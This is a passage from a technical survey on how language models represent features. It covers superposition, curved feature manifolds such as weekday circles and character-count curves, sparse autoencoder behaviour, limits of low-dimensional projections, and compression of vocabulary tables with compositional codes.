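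However, the lemma's guarantee is weak at small widths. Luisto (2025) calculated in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* that, for 768 dimensions and overlaps of roughly a third, the lemma guarantees only 13 directions, although the space has 768 perpendicular ones. This is because the lemma preserves distances in any set of points, which is more than the task requires. Luisto estimates that 768 dimensions can in practice hold between 10^3 and 10^5 directions with overlaps below 0.1. In 8,192 dimensions, the one-at-a-time rule gives more than 10^18 directions.

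### From directions to sums

These counts concern pairs of directions, but a model's vector is a sum of many. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, suppose 20 active features each have a dot product of size 0.08 with an absent one. If all the dot products are positive, the absent feature reads 1.6, more than a feature that is fully present. If their signs and sizes are instead those of random directions, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical error is √(20/4,096), or about 0.07. Whether a decoder can read the sum therefore depends on which features occur together. Good spacing doesn't guarantee that it can, because the three directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as possible and still add up to zero. Garg and colleagues accordingly call the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma only suggestive on this question, and separate theorems are needed to establish what can be read from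 sums.

The existence of so many directions also doesn't show that a trained model uses them. Elhage and colleagues trained their networks to reconstruct features the researchers had defined, whereas a language model learns to predict tokens without being given features. The researchers say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

The vectors that are easiest to inspect, the rows of vocabulary tables, are often far from perpendicular. Luisto compared all pairs of rows in several models, after scaling them to length 1. The average dot product was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.44 in one version of BERT, though only 0.02 in RoBERTa-base. All three models use vectors with 768 dimensions, where the dot products of random directions would average zero and typically differ from it by about 0.04. A row may itself be a sum of several feature directions, and tokens with features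 in common should have similar rows, so these results do not refute superposition. But the rows cannot serve as examples of the nearly perpendicular directions that the argument needs.

### When a network leaves features out

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that a network often does not store every feature, even if there is always room for another direction. They trained the same kind of tied ReLU autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average, and varied the width. In narrow networks, some features had directions of similar length, while the directions of the others shrank almost to zero, even though all the features were statistically identical. In wider networks more features had a direction, and at a critical width all of them did. The networks stored more features than dimensions both below and above the critical width,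 and the number of features per dimension was highest near it.

The explanation is a trade-off between two errors. Leaving a feature out causes an error that does not depend on the width. Storing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the width increases. The two are of similar size when the width is around

k ln(n/k)

where k is now the average number of active features. This is the critical width up to a constant factor, which depends on how much the features' values vary. So a narrow network runs short of tolerance for interference long before it runs out of nearly perpendicular directions.

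Guo and colleagues also let some features occur more often than others. Frequent features then received a larger share of a dimension and had less interference, while the rarest were the last to gain a direction. The critical width went up, although the overall loss went down. A dense vector may therefore encode common features compactly but omit many rare ones.

The theory assumes that features add linearly and, for the most part, occur independently, so it is only a rough guide to language models. For 20 active features out of a million, the formula gives a width of about 216, far below 4,096. The largest sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, with fewer than 300 active on average. If those entries were the model's features, the formula would give a width of up to about 3,500. That is close to the widths of large models, so the unknown constant would determine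 whether such a model stores all its features or drops the rarest.

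## The case against counting separate features

Calculations such as k ln(n/k) need a definite number of features, n, and sceptics doubt that there is one. Some of what a model represents, like the time of year, is continuous. Other features can be divided repeatedly, as "animal" divides into "dog" and "dog" into "poodle". In both cases, the count depends on how finely the person counting divides them.

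### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two features can be relabelled as one two-dimensional feature, so they first needed a rule for telling real cases from relabelled ones. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and two breeds of dog might never be active together. A circle is irreducible, because each coordinate limits the other to two values and both are nonzero almost everywhere. Real data rarely fit the definition exactly, so they measured degrees of reducibility.

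"Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" looked for features that span more than one dimension by sorting the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 into 1,000 groups with similar directions. It then rebuilt the model's internal states from one group at a time and plotted the results in two dimensions. One group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

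To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers trained a linear probe to read a position on the circle from the internal state at the day's token. They then moved that position to another day and set the rest of the state to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire state did. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer changed with the angle. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

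Seven separate features could also happen to lie on a circle. The researchers therefore gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Tuesday", and the resulting vectors moved from Tuesday towards Wednesday. This is easier to explain if the model represents time as a continuous quantity.

Nobody knows how common such features are, and Shi and colleagues also regard the question as open. Engels and colleagues found few they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether few exist or their method missed the rest. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and dates, and moving a state along a curve changed the model's predictions smoothly. But they wrote their prompts to vary one continuous concept at a time, so their results don't show what share of all features is curved.

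### Counting characters along a curve

The most detailed example comes from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will break, although its tokens are not labelled with their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each number of characters since the last line break, they averaged the model's internal states after an early layer. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of their variance.

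The curve can be described in two ways. The first gives a point's six coordinates, or just its distance along the curve. The second uses ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million, which the researchers had trained with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each latent is active on one stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the stretches get longer as the count rises. Usually two neighbouring latents are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the point lies between them. A reconstruction from the ten latents follows the curve closely, with slight kinks. The character count is therefore one feature in the first description and ten in the second.

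The model uses this curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer substantially hurt its predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six coordinates with the averages for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The coordinates also make the model's method easier to see. An attention head detects the end of a line by comparing the character count with the line width. It rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes their dot product large when the line is almost full. This would not work if both numbers lay on straight lines, because their product would grow with both. Describing the same step with latents requires a long list of interactions between pairs of latents, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". Searching for a single direction would have been misleading, because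 a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 (1 is perfect) even though the model does not store the count along one line.

### Why autoencoders tile curves

A sparse autoencoder can reduce its penalty on total activity by covering a curve with more latents than the curve has dimensions. On a circle of radius 1, four latents with directions of length 1, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point. A point in the direction of one latent needs a total activity of 1, while a point midway between two latents needs 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. With eight latents on the same circle, the total needed midway falls to 1.08, and with 24 it falls to 1.01.

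Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed such tiling in autoencoders trained on a circle. They also simulated a dictionary in which one very common continuous feature competes for latents with many rarer on-off features. When tiling the continuous feature with more latents kept reducing the loss for long enough, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, so counting latents would overstate the number of features by a factor of about 33.

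Real dictionaries may not have this problem. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the origin, as features vary in intensity, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, probably because each latent has a fixed threshold. A threshold high enough to restrict a latent to a short arc of one circle admits a much longer arc of a circle with twice the radius. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, too, dictionaries of different sizes covered the character-count curve with similar latents, although some latents had versions for different line widths.

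Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found that all of them spread curves over more latents than the curves' dimensions required. On the curve for years, some latents were active for years with a particular last digit, and others for years in a particular decade. A curve can be divided among latents in many ways that reconstruct it equally well. This could explain why two training runs on the same model often produce different dictionaries, and it means neither dictionary has to be the correct list of features.

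### Splitting latents and combining them

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. For instance, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. Researchers could still count features if splitting eventually stopped at a complete list of indivisible ones.

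In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical list of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. Their main experiments used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

The first experiment inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A latent that lowered the error added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it mostly repeated what was already there. Latents tended to reduce the error if their cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1) to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were below this threshold, including one for the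 phrase "make sure", so the smallest dictionary was incomplete. Other latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents.

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for the parts of such combinations by training another sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the directions of 49,152 latents. On average, four of the 2,304 latents were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words beginning with "E", among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts accounted for 55% of the variance of the directions, leaving almost half unexplained.

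The penalty on activity encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions of length 1. With six latents, a blue square activates two of them, for a total activity of 2. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each coloured shape, which reduces the total to √2, or about 1.41. The larger dictionary replaces the model's compositional code with a local one, like the one-neuron-per-object code in Thorpe's example. It has nine latents, although the model still has only six features.

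These experiments are stronger evidence against counting latents than against the existence of a definite set of features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

### Information in the arrangement

Even a complete list of features could omit how they are arranged relative to each other. A list of seven weekday features, with every text in which each is active, doesn't show that the model places Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. The same list would be just as consistent with seven nearly perpendicular directions. In the simplest account of superposition, similarity between directions is an unwanted result of having too few dimensions. On the weekday circle, it also reflects which days are close together. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large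 Language Models*, propose that cosine similarity can encode distances along curved features in general.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the circles come from. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the number of months between them. In a table of these frequencies, adjusted for how common each month's name is, every row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors, which gives month t the coordinates

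a·cos(2πt/12), a·sin(2πt/12)

where a sets the size of the circle. Further pairs of coordinates with higher frequencies add ripples. The predicted shapes matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of a large language model. The circle survived even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one that explains why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

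Superposition can explain some of this arrangement even if features are separate. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU autoencoder like the one Elhage and colleagues used, but on real text, with the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in Wikipedia passages as its features. When the autoencoder was narrow or training penalised large weights, it gave similar directions to words that often occur together. The interference was then useful, because "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle even though the researchers had defined each one in advance as a separate on-off feature. A circle of directions is therefore not enough to show that a feature is continuous, so the phrases about times between weekdays are a better test.

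### Counting at a fixed resolution

Olah's reply to the sceptics, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, is that "linear" had been used for two different claims. One is that every feature has a single dimension. The other is that features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. He considers the second far more important, and a circle can satisfy it. Each point on the circle defines a direction, which a model can scale and add to the vectors of other features. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. The equation for an internal state then needs only a small change:

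x = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + … + Aₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is a short list of values instead of one number, and Aᵢ is a matrix with one column for each value. The weekday circle counts as one feature with two dimensions, and a probe for "Tuesday" can still be a single direction.

Points on the circle can also be counted once the permitted error is fixed. If a code can only name the nearest entry in a list, a circle of radius 1 needs 32 entries to keep every error within 0.1 and 315 to keep it within 0.01, though it occupies two dimensions in both cases. The number of latents in a dictionary is likewise meaningful when reported with the dictionary's size and unexplained error. This reply works better for curves than for feature splitting, since no standard unit of error determines whether "dog" and "poodle" should count separately. The sceptics are right that a count needs a convention, but a stated convention is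 enough to compare models or prove theorems about n features.

### What a curve costs a short code

A curve is difficult for short codes because it needs many code entries, even though it needs few coordinates. Naming one of 315 points on the circle takes only 9 bits, but the codebook has to hold all 315. A sphere needs three coordinates, but locating every point on its surface to within 0.01 takes about 40,000 entries or more.

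Shared parts can shrink the codebook. For the circle, we can code each of the two coordinates as the sum of a coarse value and a fine correction, each chosen from twelve options. This takes 48 entries instead of 315 and keeps the error within 0.01. But the code grows from 9 bits to 15, because most combinations describe points off the circle.

The ten latents can represent the character count without a large codebook because their activations can take any value. A code that recorded only the most active latent would place the count in one of ten ranges averaging 15 characters each, which is too coarse to tell whether a ten-letter word still fits on the line.

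## Can low-dimensional projections be joined into the whole?

The character count occupied only six dimensions of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal states, so researchers could study it without sampling the rest of the space. This suggests another way to deal with a very large space, which is to take many small projections, each easy to sample and store, and join them into the whole. Whether this works depends on what has to be rebuilt, which may be a single vector, the distribution of all the vectors a model produces, or only a record of which vectors are neighbours.

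### Rebuilding one vector

A projection onto m dimensions turns a vector into m numbers, each the dot product of the vector with a fixed direction. Each number gives one linear equation for the vector's d coordinates, so recovering an arbitrary vector takes d independent equations. For a vector with 4,096 coordinates, 64 projections of 64 numbers each can be enough. If one is missing, a 64-dimensional set of vectors fits the other 63 equally well. The complete set contains as many numbers as the vector, so it saves no storage.

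Structure in the data can reduce the number of measurements needed. If all the vectors lie in a known 100-dimensional subspace, 100 numbers identify each one. Nonlinear methods can also recover vectors with few active features from fewer than d measurements, and codebooks can compress a fixed set of vectors that share parts. These savings come from knowing the structure, and splitting the vectors into projections doesn't increase them.

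Projections can still make vectors easier to study. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, rotated the space of internal states and split its coordinates into blocks. They trained the rotation to bring each state as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block. If a block holds one set of mutually exclusive features, such as the possible previous tokens, its points lie along a few lines and have close neighbours. If it mixes two such sets, the points spread over planes and lie farther apart.

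In GPT-2, separate blocks recorded the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of width 1,536, was also given texts with false statements such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature". When prompted to complete the sentence again, it repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the contents of one 256-dimensional block with those from a text about an invented person raised this to 100%, apparently because the block carried the model's stored information about the real person. A different block, of 64 dimensions, affected copying from the text. But the blocks together still had all 1,536 dimensions, and some of the small ones had no clear interpretation.

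### Attention heads

Transformers already work with small projections and join the results. In a model of width 2,048 with 32 attention heads, each head computes a query of 64 numbers at the current position, and a key and a value of 64 numbers each at every position it can attend to. The dot products of the query with the keys determine how much weight each position gets. The head averages the values with these weights and converts the result back to 2,048 numbers, and the model adds up the results of all 32 heads. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, found that in nearly all transformers, the number of heads is set so that the head widths add up to the model's width. Most heads have 64 to 128 dimensions, while model widths range from 512 to 8,192.

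The layer adds the attention heads' output to the internal state and passes the full state on, so the heads do not have to rebuild it. A model can therefore compute useful results from small projections while it keeps the full vector.

Small projections also have a drawback, because each head weighs the positions before the model joins the results. Suppose we want to match the query (0.6, 0.8) to the closer of two vectors, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The full dot products are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so B is closer. Suppose instead that each coordinate goes to a separate head. The first head scores A at 0.6 and B at 0, so it selects A and outputs A's first coordinate, which is 1. The second head scores A at 0 and B at 0.8, so it selects B and outputs B's second coordinate, which is also 1. The joined result is (1, 1), which is neither vector. Adding the two heads' scores before selecting would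 have given B.

Amsel and colleagues proved that matching one wide attention head can take a very large number of narrow ones. A single head as wide as the vectors, with width d, can find the nearest neighbour to any desired accuracy. With heads of width r, the number needed in one layer grows roughly like (d/r)^(1/ε), where ε is the permitted relative error. For very small errors, it grows exponentially with d − r. This is true even with only two vectors to choose from. A second layer reduces the number to a polynomial, at least for short lists of candidates, so the theorem is less of a problem for deep models.

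Head width also seems to matter in practice. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained three models of 3 billion parameters with the same attention budget, divided into 32 heads of 128 dimensions, 16 of 256, or 8 of 512. On tests of finding information in texts of 4,000 to 262,000 tokens, the models scored 36, 37 and 51 out of 100. After further training, all three averaged between 48 and 51 on short tasks. Of two smaller models with eight heads each, the one with wide queries and keys scored 38 and the one with wide values scored 31, which fits the idea that narrow comparisons are the bottleneck. The evidence is limited because they trained each 3-billion-parameter model only once and the smaller models' scores varied by several points between runs.

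### Rebuilding a distribution

Someone who studies a model through projections may want to know which combinations of values occur, as well as the values in one vector. Small projections can miss this completely. Suppose two bits are independent coin tosses and a third is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Only four triples can occur:

000, 011, 101, 110

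Suppose three bits are random except that the number of ones must be even. The possible triples are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with a probability of 1/4. In any two positions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 also have a probability of 1/4 each. Three independent coin tosses have the same pair projections, although all eight triples can occur, so nobody who sees only pairs can discover the rule, however many samples they collect. The same can happen at any width. If 4,096 bits are random except that the number of ones must be even, any 4,095 of them have the same distribution as independent coin tosses.

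Methods that check pieces two at a time can miss dependencies among three or more. Huang and Hahn, for example, merge two blocks if the contents of one give enough information about the other. This check would miss an exclusive-or rule spread over three blocks.

A slanted projection does reveal the rule. Adding the three bits is the same, apart from scale, as projecting them onto the direction (1, 1, 1). Under the exclusive-or rule the sum is always 0 or 2, whereas for independent bits it is odd half the time. In 1936, Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that a distribution is fully determined by its projections onto all lines, so two different distributions must differ in at least one of these projections. The proof uses the average of e^(i t·x) over the distribution of x, for every vector t. Each average depends only on the distribution of the number t·x, and together the averages determine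 the distribution of x.

The Cramér–Wold theorem requires projections onto all lines, of which there are infinitely many. For Gaussian and other elliptical distributions in d dimensions, Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions*, proved that (d² + d)/2 suitably chosen lines are enough and that no smaller number is. For d = 4,096, that is about 8.4 million lines. Without such an assumption about the distribution, no finite set of projections is enough, even onto d − 1 dimensions each, because there are always two different distributions that agree on all of them.

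Distributions on a finite list of k points are easier to tell apart. Fraiman and colleagues cite a result that k + 1 projections are enough to distinguish two of them, provided that no direction is perpendicular to two of the subspaces projected onto. But this condition forces nearly all of the subspaces to have at least d/2 dimensions, so the projections are not low-dimensional.

Small samples can also hide unfilled dimensions from tests that use low-dimensional projections. Some methods for training image models try to give the vectors a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions, and test this on random one-dimensional projections. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) designed batches of 256 vectors to pass such a test without filling all 64 of their dimensions. All the batches that filled only 48 dimensions passed, as did 90%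 of those that filled only 32. Using more projections did not help, because the random variation in a sample of 256 hid the differences between directions. Larger batches helped, and a test that compared the angles between whole vectors rejected every defective batch.

### Keeping track of neighbours

A search system doesn't need a full reconstruction, since it mainly has to find which vectors are close together. Perpendicular projection never increases a distance, so two vectors within a distance r are also within r in every projection. But if 64 projections onto mutually perpendicular subspaces together cover the space, two vectors can be within r in each projection and still be almost 8r apart, because the squared distances add up. Joining the lists of neighbours from separate projections therefore gives false neighbours. Adding up the squared distances avoids them, but requires all d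 coordinates again.

Even a nonlinear layout needs many dimensions to preserve most records of which pairs of points are neighbours. A layout preserves a record exactly if neighbours are always less than some distance r apart and all other pairs are at least r apart. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2026) shows that, for all but a fraction 2^(−n) of the possible records on n points, this takes at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions in ordinary Euclidean space, which is at least 667 dimensions for 10,000 points. Splitting the layout into several small ones and adding up their squared distances does not avoid the limit, because their combined coordinates form a single layout to which the same limit applies.

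The proof is a counting argument. There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible records, and each squared distance is a quadratic polynomial in the coordinates. Comparing these polynomials with r² produces too few different records to cover all the possible ones unless the number of coordinates grows in proportion to n.

The theorem rules out a method that compresses every possible record, but it does not rule out one that works for the vectors of a particular language model. In a typical record, each point is a neighbour of about half the others, whereas a search usually looks for a few close matches. If each of n points has exactly k neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows at most in proportion to k² log n. The constant is large, however, so for a million points with ten neighbours each, the upper bound is still hundreds of thousands of dimensions. If "neighbours" means vectors of width d that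 are less than r apart, the original vectors already preserve the record in d dimensions.

Snoeck and colleagues also considered layouts in spaces with any notion of distance. In these spaces, the minimum number of dimensions for most records grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of points. For a million points, their results give a minimum between about three and 20 dimensions. However, a search system that relies on dot products can't use most of these spaces.

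### When local pieces agree

Mathematicians use sheaves to describe how local data fit together. A sheaf assigns data to each part of a space, with rules for restricting the data to smaller parts. If the data agree wherever parts overlap, exactly one whole must match them all. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) calls this condition gluing. The coordinates of a vector satisfy it. For example, if three people each know a different pair of coordinates of a three-dimensional vector, and they agree on the coordinates they share, exactly one vector fits.

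Distributions do not satisfy the condition, because pair distributions that agree on every single bit may fit more than one joint distribution, as in the exclusive-or example, or none at all. Suppose each of three bits is a fair coin toss and the two bits in every pair always differ. The pair distributions agree on each single bit, but no joint distribution fits them, because three bits cannot all differ from one another. Such a failure is called an obstruction, and it can be detected only by considering all the pieces together.

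In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) looked for obstructions in the language model Llama 3.2 3B. Javidnia grouped the model's internal states into clusters of similar contexts, gave each cluster its own low-dimensional coordinates, and fitted translations between neighbouring clusters. A vector translated around a closed loop of clusters could end up with different coordinates from those it started with. Javidnia concludes that one dictionary of features may not describe a layer equally well in all contexts.

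The pieces can still belong to a common whole. Local maps of a globe all describe the same globe, yet an arrow carried around a large triangle on it comes back pointing in a different direction. In a language model, the full internal state is already a common description, and the loops only show that the small coordinate systems can't all be aligned with each other.

### Facts in twenty dimensions

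Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, built a sheaf out of paraphrases. Two sentences with the same meaning should have internal states that agree wherever the model represents that meaning. For each pair i, the researchers averaged the internal states over the tokens of each sentence and took the difference Δᵢ between the two averages. They then measured how much paraphrasing changes a direction u of length 1:

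the average of (u · Δᵢ)² over all pairs

Of the 128 directions that captured most of the variation, the paper calls the 20 with the smallest values stable and the 20 with the largest values context-dependent. It proves that, for a single layer, this is an ordinary covariance calculation. The graph of paraphrase pairs has no loops, so the obstructions that sheaf theory studies cannot arise in it.

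The researchers tested the stable directions by using them to match a paraphrase to the right fact among others of the same kind, such as the capitals of different countries. They fitted the directions on 350 facts and tested them on another 150. Across eight models, accuracy with the 20 stable directions ranged from 64 to 88% and averaged 82%. The full vectors averaged only 64%, because differences in wording affected the comparison. Twenty random directions averaged 51%, and the 20 directions with the most variation averaged 31%. An earlier workshop version by Grant and Wang reported 60 to 68% across five models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters.

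The projection's advantage over full vectors depends on the data used to fit it and the facts used to test it. When the researchers fitted the projection on paraphrases from news or online questions instead of facts, average accuracy fell to between 56 and 60%. On a separate set of 60 facts, the full vector did better in four of six models. In Mistral 7B, accuracy was 100% with the full vector and 81% with the 20 directions.

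Grant and Wang also measured how strongly the model's output depends on context. In nine models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters, setting the coordinates that varied most between paraphrases to zero changed the output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as removing other coordinates did (3.5 to 26.5 times in the workshop version). Part of this difference may come from removing more variation, because the other coordinates had only 13 to 53% as much total variability.

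Loops do appear when the graph includes the same sentences at several layers. Across six models, between 0.01% and 8% of the measured disagreement belonged to such loops. Models with a larger share tended to lose more facts when the researchers pushed the models' internal states in a random direction, but six models are too few to establish a general rule. This part of the study depends most on sheaf theory.

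None of these results shows that 20 dimensions can replace the full vector. Picking one of 150 facts takes only about 7 bits, and the researchers did the matching outside the model. To produce the next token in the right form in any context, a model must use details that a paraphrase may change. When Grant and Wang removed the 20 context-dependent directions from internal states, the models' recall of facts fell to 0–5%, even though the stable directions remained.

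## Can short codes replace the vocabulary table?

The vocabulary table, with its fixed list of rows, is the easiest part of a model to replace with short codes. Since 2017, researchers have shrunk these tables to a few percent of their original size with little loss, and some recent models have no learned input table at all. But in 2025 and 2026, several laboratories found it worthwhile to make their input tables more than a hundred times larger.

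### Building rows from shared vectors

An ordinary table stores similar words separately. "Dog" and "dogs" mean almost the same thing, yet each has a full vector of its own. Shu and Nakayama (2017), in *Compressing Word Embeddings via Deep Compositional Code Learning*, replaced the table with M codebooks of C vectors each. A token's code is a list of M numbers that select one vector from each codebook, and the token's row is the sum of the selected vectors:

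row = e₁(c₁) + e₂(c₂) + … + e_M(c_M)

Here eⱼ(cⱼ) is vector number cⱼ in codebook j. If "dog" has the code (3, 2, 4, 1) and "dogs" has (3, 2, 4, 2), their rows differ only in the vector from the fourth codebook.

A code that picks one vector from each of M codebooks, each containing C vectors, takes M log₂ C bits. Larger codebooks use these bits better than codebooks with only two vectors. For example, if 512 shared vectors are split into 256 pairs, each code takes 256 bits, but if they are split into 32 codebooks of 16, it takes only 128.

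### Training a network to make choices

Gradient descent can't directly train the choice of a codebook entry because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The count of active entries in a sparse autoencoder has the same problem. Shu and Nakayama used Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each choice with a weighted average during training.

They began with a finished table and passed each row through a small network with one hidden layer. For every codebook, the network computes C positive scores, α₁ to α_C. Entry c then gets the weight

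w_c = exp((log α_c + G_c)/τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all C entries)

where G_c is random noise, drawn afresh each time, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour the largest term. Shu and Nakayama kept τ at 1. The noise has a distribution for which log α_c + G_c is the largest term with probability α_c/(α₁ + … + α_C). The weights are therefore a softened version of a random choice, and they change smoothly with the scores.

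The network averages each codebook's vectors with these weights and adds up the M averages. Training reduces the squared distance between this sum and the original row. As long as two entries in a codebook have similar scores, the noise keeps shifting weight between them and the reconstruction fluctuates. The network can reduce its error by making one score in each codebook much larger than the rest, which brings each average close to a single vector. After training, the researchers dropped the noise and kept only the highest-scoring entry from each codebook.

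This took about 15 minutes on four graphics processors. But the method needs a finished table to approximate, so it doesn't save memory while a model is learning that table. For translation, Shu and Nakayama trained a full model, coded its table, and retrained the rest of the model from scratch, keeping the coded rows fixed.

### The storage arithmetic

Consider a table with V = 49,152 tokens and a width of d = 2,048, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per number. It takes 49,152 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or 201 MB. With M = 32 and C = 16, the coded version needs

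- 32 × 16 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 2.1 MB for the codebooks, and
- 49,152 × 32 × 4 bits = 0.8 MB for the codes.

The total is 2.9 MB, a seventieth of the original. Doubling the number of codebooks doubles it to 5.8 MB.

The codebooks stay the same size however many tokens there are, and each extra token adds a 16-byte code instead of a 4,096-byte row. For a million tokens, the coded table would be about 226 times smaller than the full one, and this factor would approach 256 as the vocabulary grew further.

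Although the codes have 2^128 possible values, they can't reproduce an arbitrary table. Every row is the sum of the first entries of all 32 codebooks plus, for each codebook, at most one of 15 differences from its first entry. All rows therefore lie in a subspace of at most 1 + 32 × 15 = 481 dimensions out of 2,048. Codes this short work well only if the rows of real tables have a lot in common.

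### Accuracy with coded tables

Shu and Nakayama tested their codes on film reviews, which a network had to classify as positive or negative, and on two translation tasks. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

| Task | Full table | Coded table | Score with full table | Score with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (accuracy, %) | 78 MB | 1.23 MB | 87.18 | 87.37 |
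| German to English (BLEU) | 35 MB | 1.05 MB | 29.45 | 29.04 |
| German to English, longer codes | 35 MB | 2.11 MB | 29.45 | 29.56 |
| English to Japanese (BLEU) | 274 MB | 2.97 MB | 37.93 | 38.10 |

With slightly more storage, the coded models outperformed the originals. Accuracy on film reviews rose to 88.15% at 2.23 MB, perhaps because sharing vectors makes it harder for a model to memorize its training data. The models were small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. The reported sizes exclude the output layer, which remained large.

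The shortest codes also merged some words. With eight codebooks of eight vectors, "Toronto", "Miami", "Denver" and four other cities all had the same code, although more than 16 million codes were available. This is harmless in a film review, but a language model with these codes would receive identical inputs for Toronto and Miami.

R V and Goyal (2025), in *Breaking Token Into Concepts*, tried a related method, which they call aggregate semantic grouping, on transformers. They cut each row of a trained table into segments and sorted the segments at each position into groups of similar ones. At one position, "father" shared a group with "mother" and "padre", and at another with "Chief" and "Prophet". They built each token's new row by joining the average segments of its groups end to end. They put the new rows into the model, then trained it on each task.

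In two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, the shared segments had 0.5% and 0.4% as many parameters as the original tables. Both models kept over 97% of their original performance on two tasks. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, mBERT's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.5% and XLM-R's from 78.0% to 77.1%. In finding names in text, mBERT's F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms, fell from 89.7 to 88.1 and XLM-R's from 88.4 to 86.5.

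The 0.4% figure counts only parameters and leaves out the codes themselves. XLM-R has about 250,000 tokens and a width of 768. Each token needs 48 choices among 1,024 groups, or 480 bits, which comes to 15 MB for the whole vocabulary. The shared segments add 1.6 MB at 16 bits per number. The original table takes 384 MB at the same precision, so the coded version is still much smaller, at about 4% of the original size.

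Losses were larger for mT5, a text-generating model in which R V and Goyal coded both the input table and the output head. With 32 segments per token, the F1 score for answering questions about a passage fell from 70.7 to 60.7, and the score for finding names in many languages after training only in English fell from 50.8 to 25.8. With 64 segments, the scores recovered to 70.0 and 44.0, and with a single set of segments shared by all positions, they reached 70.8 and 47.2. Coding an output head is therefore possible for tasks with short answers, but transfer to other languages degrades first.

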